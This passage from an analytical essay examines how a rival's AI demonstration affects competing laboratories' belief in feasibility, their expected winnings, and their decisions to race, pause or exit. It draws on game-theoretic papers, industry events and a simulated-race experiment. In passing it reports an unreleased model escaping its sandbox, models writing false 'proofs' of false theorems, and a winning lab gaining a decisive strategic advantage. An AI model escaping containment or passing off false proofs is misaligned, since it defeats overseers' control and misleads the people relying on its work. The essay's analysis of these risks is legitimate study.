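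A model may also believe too readily that a solution exists. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gave models plausible but false theorems and asked for proofs. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, accepted the false statement and produced a "proof" 29% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but an experiment on the value of telling models that a solution exists would still need to include some false reports, to check that the encouraged copies were finding more real solutions and not just writing more proofs.

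## How AI laboratories respond to a rival's demonstration

A rival's success leaves a trailing competitor better off if it raises the competitor's belief in feasibility by a larger factor than it reduces the competitor's expected winnings. In AI, this depends on how much a demonstration surprises other laboratories and how much second place is worth.

### Belief, winnings and the cost of catching up

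Many demonstrations come from doing more of something that already worked, such as training a larger model on more chips. If a laboratory is already 90% sure that ten times the computing power will produce an ability, a rival's success can raise its confidence by a factor of at most 1.11. If the rival's lead reduces the laboratory's expected winnings by more than a tenth, the laboratory is worse off overall.

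A rival's success can change a laboratory's expectations more when the method is new. For example, a laboratory might have given large-scale reinforcement learning a 20% chance of working before OpenAI released o1, and an 80% chance afterwards. A laboratory with too few chips to repeat the work would have learned less about its own chances of success.

An AI laboratory that falls behind its rivals still earns revenue, because several companies sell similar models at the same time. We can roughly estimate how much this matters with numbers from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a business worth a third as much as the prize, which it keeps whoever wins. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 2.5. If one laboratory is a year ahead of the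 other two, its chance of winning is 55%, and each laggard's chance falls from 33% to 22%. Because each laggard keeps its business, the total value it can expect falls by only 16%.

The laboratories in Gan's model never doubt that the technology is feasible. If they did doubt it, and would earn nothing if it were infeasible, a rival's success that removed the doubt would be good news for any laggard that had been less than 84% sure that the technology was feasible. The table shows how this threshold changes if a lead counts for more, or if the laggard has no other business.

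| A one-year lead multiplies the leader's odds by | Break-even belief if the laggard keeps its other business | Break-even belief if it has only its chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% | 67% |
| 37 | 54% | 8% |

These figures leave out the cost of continuing, and a laboratory that is behind may stay in the race without having gained from its rival's demonstration. If second place is profitable enough, even a laboratory that never doubted the technology was feasible will stay.

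A firm that is behind may also stay in the race because its rival's work is easy to copy. In the 1983 race for a $100 million patent, firm B needed a prize of $125 million to continue after A finished its prototype. If studying that prototype doubled B's chance of building its own, from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, B would need only $75 million and would stay, even though its belief in feasibility had not changed. AI laboratories that read their rivals' papers and train on the answers of rivals' products are often in this position.

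### If AI speeds up AI research

The bottom row of the table describes a race that an early lead nearly decides. Some researchers expect AI to become such a race, because better models help a laboratory build the next ones faster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) If AI speeds up its own development in this way, the first laboratory or country to reach AGI might soon have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everybody else.

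In Gan's model, a short delay could become a large gap. A laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, covering the first half of the distance in 15 months and the second half in three. A laboratory three months behind would therefore be only halfway there when the leader finished. Three months is roughly the recent gap between the best open models and the best closed ones.

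A rival's demonstration discourages almost any lab that is behind if the leader will go on to take the whole market. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes such a market from the start, giving the follower a share near zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would dominate so completely. They point out that if it doesn't, the losers may catch up in time. In Gan's example the laggard reaches the same ability three months later, so the dispute is about what a leader could do in those three months that its rivals couldn't later undo. Anthropic trailed OpenAI for about three years before pulling ahead in late 2025, so leads have been reversible so far, but this is only weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research.

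Fear of losing such a race could also keep laggards in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. It suggests they may do so because falling behind a competitor that reached transformative AI first would be catastrophic, and not because they have concluded for themselves that it is near. The models of patent races assume that quitting costs nothing. Firm B in the 1983 race expected to lose $4 million by continuing, but it would stay if quitting would cost it more than $4 million in lost customers for its existing products.

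### Who stopped and who stayed

Several startups stopped trying to train leading models in 2024 and early 2025. None of them gave doubts about feasibility as the reason.

Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, released a model in March 2024 that it said came close to GPT-4 while using 40% as much computing power for training. Within two weeks, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. The company could build such a model but had not found a way to make enough money from one.

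Other companies cited cost. Adept, which had raised about $415 million, said in June 2024 that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting significant attention to raising money for its models. Amazon hired its founders. Character.AI's founders left for Google in August, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and its interim chief executive later said that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a very large startup. The German company Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in funding in 2023, but its founder said a year later that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

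Character.AI also said that good models were now available from other companies. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models and by early 2025 was building products on DeepSeek's models. In Choi's model, a laggard can only repeat the leader's work or quit with nothing. But when a rival sells access to its AI model or gives the weights away, the laggard can quit and still use the result. It then has much less reason to pursue the goal itself, even though the rival has shown that the goal is feasible.

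Founders who are selling a company or raising money have an incentive to blame the market instead of their own research, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on their explanations. Still, the explanations fit the theory. Once a rival has succeeded, a laggard's decision to stay in the race should depend on whether its likely share of the winnings covers the cost, not on its earlier doubts about feasibility. In 2024, the cost of the next model was rising quickly.

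The companies that stayed in the race usually had another source of income. Four days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Meta announced that it would spend $60–65 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, though it had probably planned this before the release. In June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new laboratory.

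*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon was retiring most of its flagship models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, to concentrate on one frontier model. A company that is behind in several contests may have to abandon some of them to fund the one it thinks most valuable.

New companies also entered the race. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of building a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025. Sutskever and Murati already knew what was possible because they had helped build the leading models, but their investors may have needed a rival's demonstration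 to learn this.

### What recent models of the AI race assume

Leading laboratories have also slowed down without falling behind. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The next day, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, with everyone slowing down together but without a formal agreement. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

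The main 2026 models of the AI race are about when firms will hold back like this. In them, a rival's progress matters because it shows whether the rival is holding back too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can see when a rival stops for good. A firm that stops at a sufficiently dangerous point knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. Rivalry makes firms stop later. In one example, taking a unit of time as a year, firms stop after one year if they split the market evenly whatever they do. If each year of lead multiplies a firm's market share relative to its rival's by 2.7, the more advanced firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 years in.

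When news of a stop travels slowly, stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage, because its rival keeps advancing until it finds out. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the delay is short, they go past the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. Faster news does not always help, because a firm that is unsure whether its rival would ever stop may prefer to wait for proof, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting.

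*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can change speed at any time. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced technology is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as safety research progresses. Firms "pace" if they keep level with the threshold. In one version, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until it releases its AI model. By racing in secret, it can build a lead that its rival cannot close by racing in response.

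For example, suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 35% and cuts its rival's by about 22%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If going beyond the threshold carries a 3% yearly risk of disaster, firms can sustain pacing only if progress stays hidden for no more than about six months. At a 4% risk, they can sustain it with up to about 19 months of secrecy. Below 2.5%, they race even if nothing is hidden. (The numbers are invented to fit the paper's formulas.)

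In Gan's model, laboratories choose what share of their computing to use for making AI more capable. In the baseline, three racing laboratories each use half, and they face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If every laboratory published all its findings at once, they would almost halt this work, cutting its share to 0.06%, as they would under the best common rule. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%, and the 18-month period would lengthen to 69 months.

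Publication has this effect for two reasons. No laboratory can get ahead when its rivals immediately have everything it discovers. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them, so each takes account of all the risk it adds, whereas a racing laboratory counts only a third of it. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read the findings.

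This seems to contradict Choi, in whose race news of a success can keep a rival from quitting. But Gan's laboratories publish know-how as well as the fact of success, and they don't need encouragement because they all know from the start that the technology will work and how long it will take. If some laboratories had stopped because they doubted feasibility, the same publication could bring them back into the race, and the benefit would be smaller.

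Only one of these recent models has a parameter for uncertainty about whether the goal is possible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states that must choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They conclude that certainty encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. By this reasoning, a convincing demonstration would make a pause harder to agree on.

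Their mathematics does not quite support this reading. The parameter controls how reliably the stronger state wins. With a capability gap of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time if the parameter is 0.1 and 62% if it is 0.2. The two states' chances always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence. The states also choose only once, so neither can learn from the other's success.

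| Model | What firms or states see of each other | Effect of seeing more | Can the goal be infeasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped, perhaps after a delay | Usually makes stopping easier | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival's progress, perhaps after a delay | Makes pacing easier | No |
| Gan | In the publication case, all findings at once | Slows everyone to the coordinated pace | No |
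| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing before they choose | Not in the model | In name only |

Therefore, none of these models contains a feasibility signal. This matters for their conclusions about pausing. A laboratory may pause partly because it doubts that the next step will pay off, and such a pause would last only until a rival showed that the step did pay off.

### An experiment on falling behind

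People in a simulated race may take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people recruited online who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2.4 units rather than 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe.

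A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even at the highest maximum, players have a strong incentive to play Unsafe. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, each ends with 59 units. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of 99.4. The rival may respond by playing Unsafe too.

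Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about falling behind come from later, exploratory analysis.

The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players imitated their rivals. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just done so. The evidence that a player's position in the race mattered is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly raised the odds.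 The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

In the experiment, a rival's progress can't signal that the goal is feasible, because every move advances a player by a known distance. It shows only that the rival is ahead or willing to take risks. Players also can't quit, so the experiment can't show whether falling behind would have driven them out. To test Choi's idea, experimenters could make progress impossible in some games, without telling players which, and let players quit.

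Language models have played this game too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Showing or withholding a capability

A laboratory has a reason to keep its abilities quiet if demonstrating them would bring doubtful rivals back into a dangerous race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this kind of risk more generally in a 2011 paper on information hazards, which are risks that come from spreading true information. Like Wiener, he used the nuclear bomb as an example of an idea that is dangerous even without the details, since merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes somebody else more likely to succeed in building one. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which come from drawing people's attention to something they could already have known. The release of o1 may have affected DeepSeek in this way, since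 DeepSeek was already using the method.

In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom argued that being open about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that being open about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A leader that is a year ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but not if openness cuts its lead to two months. Roussel and colleagues attribute a similar result to a model by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which teams that know too much about each other's progress skimp on safety.

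A demonstration in one country might even provoke an attack by another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states believe AGI brings a decisive advantage, they have a reason to go to war to stop an adversary from getting it.

People who favour showing capabilities can reply that secrecy delays rivals only briefly. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a small version and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. By August, two young computer scientists had built what they described as a replica with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November. This case doesn't isolate the effect of the announcement, because OpenAI had also described how the model worked. Secrets also leak, and rivals can react to rumours even when they are false, as the 2026 rumours about Navier–Stokes and factoring were.

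The stronger reason for showing capabilities is that governments may not act without a demonstration, as Moscow's slow response to reports about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima suggests. A public demonstration may persuade officials who would dismiss a company's warning, but it will also show rivals that the capability is possible.

A laboratory could tell the government about its progress privately. Outside testers can examine an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and officials can then prepare defences without a public announcement. But in Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, firms hold back only if they can see that their rivals are holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through evaluators such as the research group METR working inside the company. If the evaluators report only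 to the government, rivals still cannot see whether the firm is holding back.

Safety audits alone would not reassure rivals about one another's speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it neither limits how fast they develop AI nor imposes penalties, and predicts that it will not slow the race.

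Evaluators could instead publish only whether each laboratory had stayed within an agreed limit on computing or ability. Rivals would then know that the others were holding back, without learning that something new was possible. This would work only while everyone complied, because if one laboratory were reported to have exceeded the limit, the others would learn that the next step was feasible and that a rival had already taken it.
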